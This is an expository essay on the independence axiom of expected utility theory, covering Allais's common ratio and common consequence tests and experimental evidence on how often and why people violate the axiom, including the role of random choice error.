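# The Independence Axiom in Human Choice and in Arguments About Rational Agents

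## What the independence axiom says

The independence axiom is a condition on preferences between gambles. If someone prefers gamble P to gamble Q, the axiom requires them also to prefer a coin toss between P and a third gamble R to the same coin toss between Q and R, whatever R is and however biased the coin. It is one of four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. An agent that satisfies all four assumptions behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the gamble with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

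Most of the dispute over expected utility is about the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, call independence the most central idea in risk theory since the middle of the twentieth century, and note that critics of expected utility often build their alternatives by weakening it.

### Lotteries, mixtures and preferences

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. The probabilities add up to 1, and 3,000 for sure is a lottery with one outcome. Outside casinos, few real decisions come with known probabilities. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of graduate lecture notes, treats the known-probability case as a step towards the harder one, in which the agent must also supply the probabilities.

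A mixture of two lotteries, written aP + (1 − a)R, is a lottery that gives a chance a of playing P and a chance 1 − a of playing R. If P is an 80% chance of 4,000 and R always pays nothing, the mixture with a = 0.25 gives a 20% chance of 4,000, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

That multiplication assumes that the agent regards a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, calls this the principle of compound lotteries and points out that almost all the early axiom systems built it into their mathematics, where it's easy to miss. The lecture notes *Risk* list it explicitly as a fifth axiom, called Reduction. Someone who cares about the number of stages could depart from expected utility without violating independence.

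The notation P ≽ Q means that the agent finds P at least as good as Q, P ≻ Q means that it strictly prefers P to Q, and P ~ Q means that it is indifferent between them. Experimenters observe only choices, and they usually assume that these match preferences.

### The four axioms

- Completeness: for any P and Q, either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P (or both). The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
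- Continuity: if P ≽ Q ≽ R, then some probability a makes Q ~ aP + (1 − a)R. A middling lottery is exactly as good as some mixture of a better one and a worse one.
- Independence: for any P, Q and R, and any a above 0 and up to 1, P ≽ Q if and only if aP + (1 − a)R ≽ aQ + (1 − a)R.

The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss. In Machina's (2008) version, in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, the agent gets R if the coin lands tails and either P or Q if it lands heads, and must choose between P and Q before the toss. The choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent is in effect choosing between P and Q, and ought to choose as it would have without the coin.

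An older argument for the axiom rests on a difference between lotteries and bundles of goods. The value of a left shoe depends on whether one also has the right shoe, so it would be silly to require preferences over left shoes to ignore the rest of the bundle. But only one outcome of a lottery happens. Nobody who wins P also gets R, so R cannot complement or spoil P. Fishburn and Wakker find this argument in von Neumann and Morgenstern, and again in the economist Paul Samuelson, who credited his conversion to the axiom in 1950 to "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive*.

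The French economist Maurice Allais, the axiom's most famous critic, was not persuaded. As Mongin reconstructs his reply, an 11% chance of a fortune means something different to a person depending on whether the other 89% brings the same fortune or nothing. On this view, the chances can complement each other even though the outcomes cannot coexist. Much of the later argument is about whether it is legitimate to care about this.

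Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom explicitly. They applied mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only under a form of independence: replacing a lottery with an equally good one must leave the value of the mixture unchanged. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements in 1950, in the same issue of one journal, and Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 where von Neumann and Morgenstern had implicitly assumed the axiom. Around then, the statistician Leonard Savage developed the sure-thing principle, a counterpart for events without stated probabilities. In his example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won, should buy it without waiting for the result.

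The independence axiom is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option to the menu should not reverse a choice between the old ones. A diner who picks apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry, violates that condition. In the independence axiom, R is a possible result of both options already on offer, not an extra option. An agent can satisfy the menu condition and still violate the axiom. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries only by their worst possible outcome has a fixed ranking, so new options never reverse its choices between old ones. It strictly prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both are mixed with a chance of nothing, the worst outcome of each is nothing, so the preference disappears.

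### What the theorem proves

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u, giving each outcome x a utility u(x), such that

P ≽ Q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under P and Q. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The result is beyond dispute as mathematics, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, provide a computer-checked proof.

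A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can receive nothing, 3,000 or 4,000. Continuity implies that some chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise, is as good to the agent as 3,000 for sure. Suppose that chance is 85%. Set u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.85 and u(4,000) = 1. Now consider a lottery with a 50% chance of 3,000, a 10% chance of 4,000 and a 40% chance of nothing. By independence, replacing the 3,000 with an 85% chance of 4,000 makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The agent then has a 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.525 chance of 4,000, which equals the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery over these outcomes can be reduced to a chance of 4,000 in this way. Independence also implies that a bigger chance of the better prize is better, so the agent ranks all these lotteries by expected utility.

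Choosing 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Any other function of the form au + b, with a greater than 0, represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The axioms therefore determine utility except for its scale and zero point. A nonlinear transformation of u would change the preferences it represents. For example, taking the square root of u leaves the ranking of sure outcomes unchanged but raises u(3,000) from 0.85 to about 0.92. This describes a more cautious agent, who would need about a 92% chance of 4,000 to give up a sure 3,000.

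So within expected utility, only the shape of u represents attitudes to risk. Whether u also measures how strongly a person feels about money is a separate question. Allais thought the expected utility formula made no sense unless it did, but according to Mongin, most followers of von Neumann and Morgenstern held that it did not.

The theorem allows an agent to be cautious or reckless and does not require it to compute anything. A single choice between a safe and a risky option will almost never show that the agent violates the axioms, because some utility function will usually fit that choice. To test independence, an experimenter needs at least two choices that the axiom links.

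### The probability triangle

When there are only three possible outcomes, every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits the diagram to Marschak. In Machina's version, the horizontal axis shows p₁, the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows p₃, the probability of the best. The middle outcome has the remaining probability, so the corner where both axes start represents getting the middle outcome for certain. Lotteries get better as one moves up or to the left.

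Writing u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the three utilities, the expected utility of a point is

u₂ − (u₂ − u₁)p₁ + (u₃ − u₂)p₃.

Points with the same expected utility lie on a straight line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). The slope does not depend on the probabilities, so it is the same everywhere in the triangle and the indifference lines are parallel. Economists call this property linearity in the probabilities. More cautious agents have steeper lines because they need a larger increase in p₃ to make up for a given increase in p₁.

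Independence makes indifference curves straight and parallel. If P and Q are equally good, then by independence, mixing each of them with Q in the same proportion gives equally good results. One result is Q itself, and the other is a point on the segment between P and Q. This holds for any proportion, so the whole segment is a straight indifference line. Mixing both P and Q with a third lottery R, again in the same proportion, shrinks the segment towards R without rotating it. By independence its two ends are still equally good, so the shrunken segment is also an indifference line, parallel to the original. Without independence, the other three axioms still guarantee a consistent ranking, but its indifference curves can bend, or be steep in one part of the triangle and flat in another.

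### The two standard tests

Both tests go back to Allais, and both consist of two choices. The first pair usually offers a sure outcome. The second pair comes from the first by a change that makes no difference under the axiom. In the common ratio test the change is to scale down all the winning probabilities by the same factor, here to a quarter of what they were:

| Common ratio test | Safer option | Riskier option |
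| --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Second pair | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |

The remaining probability brings nothing. Setting u(0) = 0, an expected utility maximiser prefers the safer option in the first pair when

u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000),

and in the second pair when

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.20 u(4,000).

Dividing the second inequality by 0.25 gives the first. Whatever the agent's utilities are, both inequalities hold or both fail, so the agent cannot switch from the safer option in one choice to the riskier option in the other. The agent with u(3,000) = 0.85 takes the safer option both times, while one with 0.75 takes the riskier option both times.

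The common consequence test replaces an outcome that both options share with a worse one. Allais used prizes of 100 and 500 million francs, but later writers often use 1 and 5 million.

| Common consequence test | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 1 million for sure | 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second pair | 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing |

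Here the shared part is an 89% chance of 1 million, which becomes an 89% chance of nothing. Choosing the safer option in the first pair means

u(1m) > 0.89 u(1m) + 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing the safer option in the second pair means

0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves the same inequality again.

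This algebra uses the whole theory, so it doesn't show that a switch violates independence in particular. Mongin isolates independence by rewriting the options. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In the first pair, both options contain an 89% chance of 1 million, and the other 11% brings either 1 million or L. In the second pair, both contain an 89% chance of nothing, and the other 11% again brings either 1 million or L. By independence, the choice in each pair depends only on whether 1 million is better than L. The common ratio test is simpler, since each option in its second pair is a 25% chance of playing the matching option in the first. Both rewritings rely on the principle of compound lotteries, so a defender of independence could say that a switch violates that principle instead. Most decision theorists don't, and Mongin suspects the most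 influential reason is that rival theories are mathematically easier to develop if they keep the principle.

In the triangle, the riskier option of each pair lies up and to the right of the safer one, and what matters is the slope of the line joining them. For the common ratio test the slope is 4 in both pairs. For the common consequence test it is 10 in both, and the four lotteries form a parallelogram, as EconPort (2006), a teaching site for experimental economics, notes. Parallel indifference lines are either steeper than these joining lines, in which case the agent plays safe twice, or flatter, in which case it gambles twice. (If the slopes are equal, the agent is indifferent in both pairs.)

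Many people do switch. When they switch from the safer option in the first pair to the riskier one in the second, experimenters call it a common ratio effect or a common consequence effect, depending on the test. The opposite switch, called the reverse effect, also violates the axiom.

### Describing, judging and predicting

The axiom can be used as a description of how people choose or as a standard of rationality, which is a claim about how they ought to choose. If people switch in enough well-run experiments, that can show the description is false. It can't refute the standard, however many people switch, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic.

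Economists were already drawing this distinction at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Marschak defended only the normative use, and Samuelson gave up entirely on the theory's empirical validity. Allais, who opposed them, agreed that the only open question was whether a *rational* man had to obey the axiom. Mongin argues on this basis that Allais devised the common consequence test to challenge the axiom as a normative standard, using choices that prudent and reflective people would stand by, and that the test was treated as an empirical refutation only later.

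The theorem proves that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it leaves open whether a rational agent must accept the axioms. The lecture notes *Risk* state that this requires a further argument, and mention the influential argument that an agent who violates the axioms is disposed to make patently bad choices when decisions come in several stages.

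A third use is prediction. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay written with advanced AI in mind, raises the obvious question of why an artificial intelligence would care which formalism is popular among academics. The usual answer is that an agent that departs from expected utility will accept needless losses, and that very capable agents won't. Like a description, this is a claim about what agents will do, but it relies on the normative argument and adds the causal premise that whatever makes an agent capable also removes its violations of the axiom.

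That premise makes the human evidence interesting here. People are capable agents by most standards, they have always had to handle risk, and researchers have been putting Allais's choices to them since 1952. If people break the axiom for stable reasons and stand by their choices after thinking them over, then the kind of capability humans have doesn't lead to compliance, and anyone making the prediction needs to explain why other capable agents would be different. If the violations are mostly slips that people take back once they notice them, the human record seems more like support for the prediction. Counting how many people switch isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to know why people switch.

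## How often people break the axiom in choice experiments

Allais published both tests in 1953 as thought experiments. He made the prizes enormous because he thought that certainty mattered most when the sums were large compared with a person's wealth. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) estimates that his 100 million francs would be about $3.25 million today. His common ratio example was more extreme than the version with 3,000 and 4,000. The first pair offered 100 million francs for sure or a 98% chance of 500 million. The second pair divided both chances by 100, leaving a 1% chance of 100 million or a 0.98% chance of 500 million.

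Someone who takes the sure fortune in the first pair may well choose the bigger prize in the second, where both options will almost certainly pay nothing. Allais attributed this to a preference for security. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called it the certainty effect, meaning that people give an outcome extra weight because it is certain. This is a proposed explanation for the common ratio and common consequence effects, which are patterns of choice that could have other causes.

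In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky gave their subjects the version with 3,000 and 4,000, using hypothetical prizes. In the first pair, 80% took the sure 3,000. In the second, 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. These shares add up to 145%, so at least 45% of subjects must have made the common ratio switch. The exact share is unknown because the raw data have not survived, according to *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022). It could be as high as 65%, in which case another 20% switched the other way.

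The share taking the safer option fell by 45 points, from 80% to 35%. Such a drop always equals the share of people who switch from safer to riskier minus the share who switch the other way.

### Pooling the experiments

Early experimenters mostly copied Allais's questions, converting the francs into dollars and paying participants nothing. Experiments with small real prizes began only at the end of the 1980s, and several of them found a weaker effect or the opposite one. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) gathered the choices from 81 common consequence experiments to make sense of the conflicting results. They did the same for 143 common ratio experiments. All of these experiments have a sure option in the first pair.

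| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 81 | 143 |
| People's answers to both pairs | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Standard effect | 38 (46.9%) | 85 (59.4%) |
| No effect | 27 (33.3%) | 43 (30.1%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 (19.8%) | 15 (10.5%) |

An experiment counts as showing an effect if switches in one direction outnumber switches in the other by more than chance would explain. The table therefore shows the direction of violations but gives little information about how common they are. In one laboratory experiment with small hypothetical prizes, only 4 of 79 students broke the axiom, but it counts as showing the standard effect because all four switched from the safer option to the riskier one. In another, 53% of 197 people broke the axiom, but it counts as showing no effect because 29% switched one way and 24% the other. Across the common consequence experiments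 that Blavatskyy and colleagues list, the share of people who broke the axiom ranged from 5% to 74%.

Much of that range depends on how experimenters present the question. The economist John Conlisk gave 236 people Allais's common consequence test in its usual form, with hypothetical millions, and 44% made the standard switch while 7% made the reverse one. He gave another 212 people a version that laid out the lotteries in three steps, and 11% made the standard switch while 17% made the reverse one. Compared with lotteries described in stages or as frequencies, a plain list of probabilities raises the share making the standard switch by about 14 percentage points in the common consequence test and 21 in the common ratio test, after allowing for other differences between experiments.

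In the common ratio test, the effect is also stronger when the scaling factor is smaller. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that lowering the factor from the typical 0.25 to Allais's 0.01 would raise the share of people making the standard switch by about 13 percentage points. Rank-dependent utility and other theories that use probability weighting can account for this.

The result of the common consequence test depends mainly on how the riskier option divides the probability it takes from the middle prize. Allais divided 11% very unevenly, with 10% going to the top prize and 1% to nothing. In his second pair, people then compare an 11% chance with a 10% chance, which look nearly the same, so they tend to choose the larger prize. With an even division, say 25% to the top prize and 25% to nothing, the second pair becomes a 50% chance of the middle prize against a 25% chance of the top one.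 That difference is hard to ignore, so the safer option looks better. In Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment with this even division, 44% of the 70 subjects made the reverse switch and 4% made the standard one.

Both effects are stronger when the middle prize is close to the top prize, as with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. When Blavatskyy moved the middle prize further from the top one in an earlier common ratio experiment, the effect reversed.

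The effect of real money is harder to determine. In the pooled common consequence data, standard switches outnumber reverse ones by about three to one when prizes are hypothetical, but reverse switches are slightly more common when prizes are real. However, the experiments with real pay also had much smaller prizes, and many used even divisions of probability. After adjusting for these differences, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that hypothetical pay raises the share of participants making the standard switch by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise.

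Larger hypothetical prizes strengthen both effects. Larger real prizes are associated with more standard switches in the analysis of the common consequence test but fewer in the analysis of the common ratio test. Neither analysis has much data on large real prizes. The median top prize in the common ratio experiments with real pay was $34. Among the common consequence experiments with real pay, one offered a top prize of $1,700 and none of the others went much above $100.

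Blavatskyy and colleagues call the common consequence effect fragile. This seems right if "fragile" means that an experimenter can make the effect appear, vanish or reverse by changing the question. Reverse switches also violate the axiom, so the effect's fragility doesn't show that people mostly obey it. The percentages in the table also depend on which questions experimenters asked. If more experimenters had divided the probability evenly, the reverse effect would have a larger share.

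### Raising the stakes

Economists have often argued that people would follow expected utility if enough money were at stake, but Allais predicted the opposite. Gneezy and colleagues tested this in Nairobi, where a research budget can pay for prizes that are very large by local standards. They gave the common consequence test to 955 university students. In the low-stakes version, the middle prize was 100 Kenyan shillings and the top prize was 500. In the high-stakes version, both were 100 times larger. The top prize of 50,000 shillings was about $400, or roughly four to five months of a typical participant's income.

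Each student who played for real money made only one choice, from either the first pair or the second. Many experiments ask each person for several choices and then pay out one at random, but then the sure option isn't really sure, because it pays only if the draw selects that question. The drawback of the Nairobi design is that the researchers couldn't see whether any individual playing for real money switched, so they had to compare the share taking the safer option in one group with the share in another. Students who faced hypothetical prizes answered both questions.

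| Prizes | Took safer option, first pair | Took safer option, second pair | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Small, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. Under the axiom, every gap should be zero. Large real prizes more than doubled the gap, a statistically significant increase. The gap grew even though the researchers described the chances as balls with prizes on them, a kind of frequency format that tends to weaken the effect.

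Part of the increase occurred because more students took the sure option, so more could switch away from it. With small real prizes, only 14.8% took the sure option, so the gap could be at most 14.8 points, and it was about two thirds of that. With large prizes, the gap could be as large as 56 points, and it was less than half of that. Higher stakes clearly made net violations more common among the students as a whole, but they may not have made a student who liked the sure option any more likely to abandon it in the second pair.

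Among students offered large hypothetical prizes, 38% made the standard switch and 8% made the reverse one. Their choices were closer to those of students playing for large real prizes than were the choices of students playing for small real prizes. The gap between standard and reverse switches was also closer to the gap for large real prizes (6.7 percentage points away, against 14.3 for small real prizes), but the difference between those two distances was well within chance. Still, these results make it harder to dismiss the early findings just because nobody was going to receive the millions.

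### Starting from the risky choice

In most common ratio experiments, most people will accept the sure amount. Someone who takes it in the first pair can break the axiom only by switching to the riskier option in the second. The reverse switch is possible only for people who gamble in the first pair, and only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects gambled there. About a third of the common ratio experiments in the pooled data use exactly Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. Blavatskyy complained in 2010 that the effect was "already pre-programmed" in designs of this kind.

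Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, tried to avoid the problem by not choosing the questions by hand. They used 45 lotteries over prizes of $10, $20 and $30, spaced evenly across the probability triangle. Some are much better than $20 for sure, some are much worse, and many are close. Subjects chose between $20 for sure and a lottery. They also chose between the same two options after each was mixed with $10 for sure, so that the original option kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the probability. The usual common ratio test mixes in $0 instead of $10.

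The main version had 118 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each subject answered 17 of the unmixed questions and the three mixtures of each, for a total of 68 choices in random order. About half of the 17 had a nearly certain option in place of the sure $20. One of the 68 choices, drawn at random, determined the subject's payment.

When subjects had chosen the sure $20 in the unmixed question, they broke the axiom in 15% of comparisons with a mixed question, versus 39% when they had chosen the lottery. Two thirds of violations were switches from the riskier option to the safer one, which Jain and Nielsen call the reverse certainty effect. The pattern held for 81% of subjects, who broke the axiom at a higher rate after choosing the riskier option than after choosing the safer one.

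These rates are compatible with the classic results. Suppose that 100 people face a first pair like Kahneman and Tversky's, and that 80 take the sure option. If 15% of those 80 switch, that makes 12 standard violations. If 39% of the other 20 switch, that makes 8 reverse ones. The experimenter would see more standard switches than reverse ones, even though each person who gambled was more than twice as likely to switch. (The rates come from a different set of questions and much smaller prizes, so this is only an illustration. Kahneman and Tversky's own net movement of 45 points was far larger.)

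The certainty effect also makes a more specific prediction, that people will take the $20 when it is sure but prefer the riskier option in all three mixtures, where nothing is sure. Jain and Nielsen collected 997 sets of four linked choices that began with a sure $20. This pattern occurred in 29 of them. The opposite pattern, taking the lottery first and the safer option in every mixture, occurred in 72. In 584 sets, or 59%, the subject obeyed the axiom throughout.

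Jain and Nielsen then replaced the sure $20 with a nearly certain lottery, with a 90% chance of $20 and a 5% chance each of $10 and $30. The overall rate of violations fell only slightly, from 25% to 22%, and violations were still much more common after a risky choice. They got similar results when they mixed the options with an equal chance of all three prizes, and again when they lowered every prize by $10 so that the worst outcome was nothing. This last check matters because the sure option in the standard tests is also the only one that cannot leave a person with nothing.

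The pandemic had forced Jain and Nielsen to run the zero-prize version online, so they also repeated the original experiment online with 95 new subjects, and got a different result. In questions with a sure $20, these subjects broke the axiom in 29% of comparisons after choosing the sure option and 24% after choosing the lottery. In questions with a nearly certain option instead, the rates were 19% and 26%. When both kinds of question were combined, the two rates did not really differ. Reverse violations were common in every version, but the finding that they are much more common than standard ones is less secure.

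Random errors could produce switches in both directions. Jain and Nielsen tried to allow for this by comparing questions on which subjects were equally divided, and still found that reverse violations were more frequent. The certainty effect seems unlikely to be the main reason people break the axiom in general. It may well explain much of their behavior in the region Allais picked out, where the prizes are very large and the alternative to a sure fortune carries a small risk of getting nothing.

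### Testing all the axioms together

All of these experiments treat a switch as evidence against independence, which assumes that the subjects satisfy more basic requirements, such as having a consistent ranking. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Ever Since Allais*. Each of their 168 students divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, rather than choosing between two lotteries. At the end, the computer would pick one of the three accounts with equal probability, and the student would receive the tokens in it. The price of a token varied between accounts and from round to round. A cautious student could buy equal amounts in all three accounts to guarantee a fixed payment, while a bold one could put everything into the cheapest. Earlier experiments of this kind used two accounts, so the options formed a line on the screen.

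With 50 choices from each student, the researchers could check three requirements, each stricter than the one before.

- Ordering requires the choices to fit some complete and transitive ranking in which more tokens are better. A student fails if they choose bundle A when they could have afforded B, and on another occasion choose B when A would have cost less.
- Monotonicity adds that a student should never choose a lottery when they could have had one that is better whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose tokens cost 1 in the red account and 2 in the blue. Buying one red token and two blue ones costs 5. Buying two red and one blue costs 4, and it gives exactly the same lottery, because the accounts are equally likely to pay.
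- Expected utility adds the rest of independence. Among other things, how a student trades off tokens in the red and blue accounts must not depend on how many tokens are in the third.

Independence implies monotonicity for anyone who prefers more money. Dembo and colleagues separate the two because most rival theories keep monotonicity and give up only the rest of independence. They use "departures from independence" to mean departures beyond any failure of monotonicity.

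Hardly anyone makes 50 perfectly consistent choices, so the researchers measured how much they would have to shrink each student's budgets before the choices satisfied each requirement. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and a score of 0.95 means the student may have wasted as much as 5% of the budget. For ordering alone, 63% of students scored above 0.95, compared with 28% for ordering plus monotonicity and 16% for expected utility.

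On average, the budgets had to shrink by 12.5% before the choices satisfied ordering and monotonicity, and by another 2.3 percentage points before they satisfied expected utility. The first reduction was larger than the second for 85% of students. For 65 of the 168 students, expected utility fitted exactly as well as ordering and monotonicity alone, so a failure of independence explained none of their departure from expected utility.

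The test would be too easy if anyone who satisfied monotonicity also came close to satisfying expected utility. Dembo and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated subjects who chose at random but never violated ordering or monotonicity. Only about 20% scored above 0.9 for expected utility. In a version with two accounts, more than 80% did, which is one reason for using three.

The theories that economists built to explain Allais's choices also require ordering and monotonicity, so they can improve on expected utility only by explaining the small gap that remains after violations of those two requirements. The result also makes it harder to say what the violations mean. Allais defended switching in his own examples as reasonable, but most of the students' departure from expected utility in this experiment came from choices that hardly anyone would defend, such as paying 5 for a lottery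 that is on sale for 4.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people satisfy independence in Allais's tests. Each account always had a one-in-three chance of paying, so the students never had to compare an 11% chance of winning with a 10% chance, or a sure fortune with a gamble that had a 1% risk of paying nothing. A student whose choices were very inconsistent might also have violated independence in ways that the scores could not isolate.

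In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to choices in which some probabilities are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments suggested that people avoid bets with unknown odds. Such avoidance conflicts with Savage's version of expected utility, which rests on the sure-thing principle. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 154 subjects faced the same three-account task. They knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds chance was split between the other two.

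Scores for ordering and for expected utility were distributed in much the same way as in the experiment with known odds, so not knowing the odds did not make people less consistent. But rival theories accounted for more of the behaviour this time. While 29% of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, 68% did so under the broadest class of theories that let a person act as if the unknown odds changed from one choice to the next. No single alternative suited everyone. A model that allows for dislike of unknown odds fitted 43% of subjects better, while another 45% were better described as treating all three accounts as equally likely but not necessarily maximising expected utility.

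## Whether random error explains the violations

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, asked 115 students in Zurich to make each of 12 lottery choices 11 times. Students chose the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once. So a switch in an Allais-type test may be a mistake by someone who prefers the safer option in both pairs.

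A surplus of standard switches is evidence against the axiom if random errors are equally common in both directions, because the errors then cancel out. In the common ratio test, errors may be more common in one direction, so they could produce the surplus.

### How noise can create a common ratio effect

Suppose an expected utility maximiser with u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.85 and u(4,000) = 1 faces the usual test with 3,000 and 4,000. The second pair of gambles divides the winning probabilities by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Suppose also that in both pairs the person misjudges this difference by a random amount, equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.10 and +0.10.

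| | First pair | Second pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility of safer option | 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Expected utility of riskier option | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Chance of choosing the safer option | 75% | 56% |

In the first pair, the person chooses wrongly only if the error is below −0.05, which happens 25% of the time. In the second pair, an error below −0.0125 is enough, which happens 44% of the time. If the two errors are independent, 33% of such people make the standard switch (0.75 × 0.44) and 14% make the reverse one (0.25 × 0.56). An experimenter would report a common ratio effect, even though everyone obeys the axiom apart from their errors.

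The example assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this as a robust regularity, which psychologists have documented since the 1890s.

The direction of the effect depends on what people prefer. Someone with u(3,000) = 0.75 prefers the gamble in both pairs, but the same errors would make them choose the safer option 25% of the time in the first pair and 44% in the second, which is the reverse of the standard effect. Most common ratio experiments use questions in which the majority takes the sure amount, so noise would mostly push their results towards the standard effect.

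This argument doesn't apply to the common consequence test. Replacing a shared outcome subtracts the same amount from both expected utilities, so the difference between them stays the same, and errors of the same size produce the same choice shares in both pairs. Noise could create a common consequence effect only if the errors differed between the pairs, for example because people judge a sure option more accurately.

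McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that common ratio experiments reveal little about underlying preferences without strong assumptions about noise. The paper's online appendix (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much noise could reduce the share of people choosing the safer option from the first pair to the second. Suppose that half the population prefers the safer option in both pairs and the other half prefers the riskier one. If the first half always chooses its preferred option in the first pair and guesses in the second, while the other half guesses in the first pair and always chooses its preferred option in the second, the share choosing the safer option falls from 75% to 25%.

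It seems odd that the two halves would find different pairs difficult. If everyone is at least as error-prone in the second pair as in the first, the share taking the safer option can fall by at most half, which here means from 80% to 40%. Kahneman and Tversky found a fall from 80% to 35%, slightly more than this allows but within the looser limit of 50 percentage points.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

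McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with valuation tasks. In one task, people state the sure amount they find exactly as good as, say, an 80% chance of $30. The matching task scales both probabilities, 100% and 80%, down by the same factor. If the factor is 0.2, people state the prize that would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two answers are the same. Someone who puts extra value on certainty will accept a smaller amount when it is sure, so their second answer will be higher.

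Random error can push the chance of choosing either option toward 50%, but it moves a stated amount up or down. If the upward and downward errors balance, larger errors in the second task don't create a gap between the average amounts stated in the two tasks.

The experiment had 900 online participants. Each participant had one scaling factor (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and valued gambles with winning chances of 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%. In half of the tasks they named the middle prize, as above, and in the other half they named the top prize. This gave 30 comparisons between an unscaled valuation and a scaled one. In 5 of them, significantly more people deviated in the standard direction than in the reverse direction. In 11, significantly more deviated in the reverse direction, and in 14 the difference was not significant. McGranaghan and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic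 common ratio preference.

The standard pattern did appear close to the probabilities Kahneman and Tversky used. With an 80% chance and a scaling factor of 0.2, 140 people deviated in the standard direction and 104 in the reverse direction when they named the middle prize. When they named the top prize, the counts were 174 and 79. But the average gap in the middle prize was only about $1. McGranaghan and colleagues also fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory of weighted probabilities, to the unscaled valuations. The fitted theory predicted gaps of roughly $3 to $9, depending on the probabilities, while the observed average gaps ranged from −$2.05 to $1.00.

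The same people then made paired choices in 120 versions of the common ratio test, with 57 to 101 people in each. McGranaghan and colleagues held the probabilities fixed and varied the prizes. When people chose between a sure $8 and an 80% chance of $30, with a scaling factor of 0.2, reverse switches were slightly more common than standard ones (13% against 9%). When the sure amount was $20, standard switches were much more common (39% against 15%). The noise argument predicts this kind of change, since more people prefer the sure amount as it rises.

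If people differed in taste but chose without noise, then under fairly mild assumptions, an offer $2 above their indifference point should produce the same surplus of standard switches as an offer $2 below it. The surplus was not symmetric, which is good evidence that noise affects the results of choice experiments.

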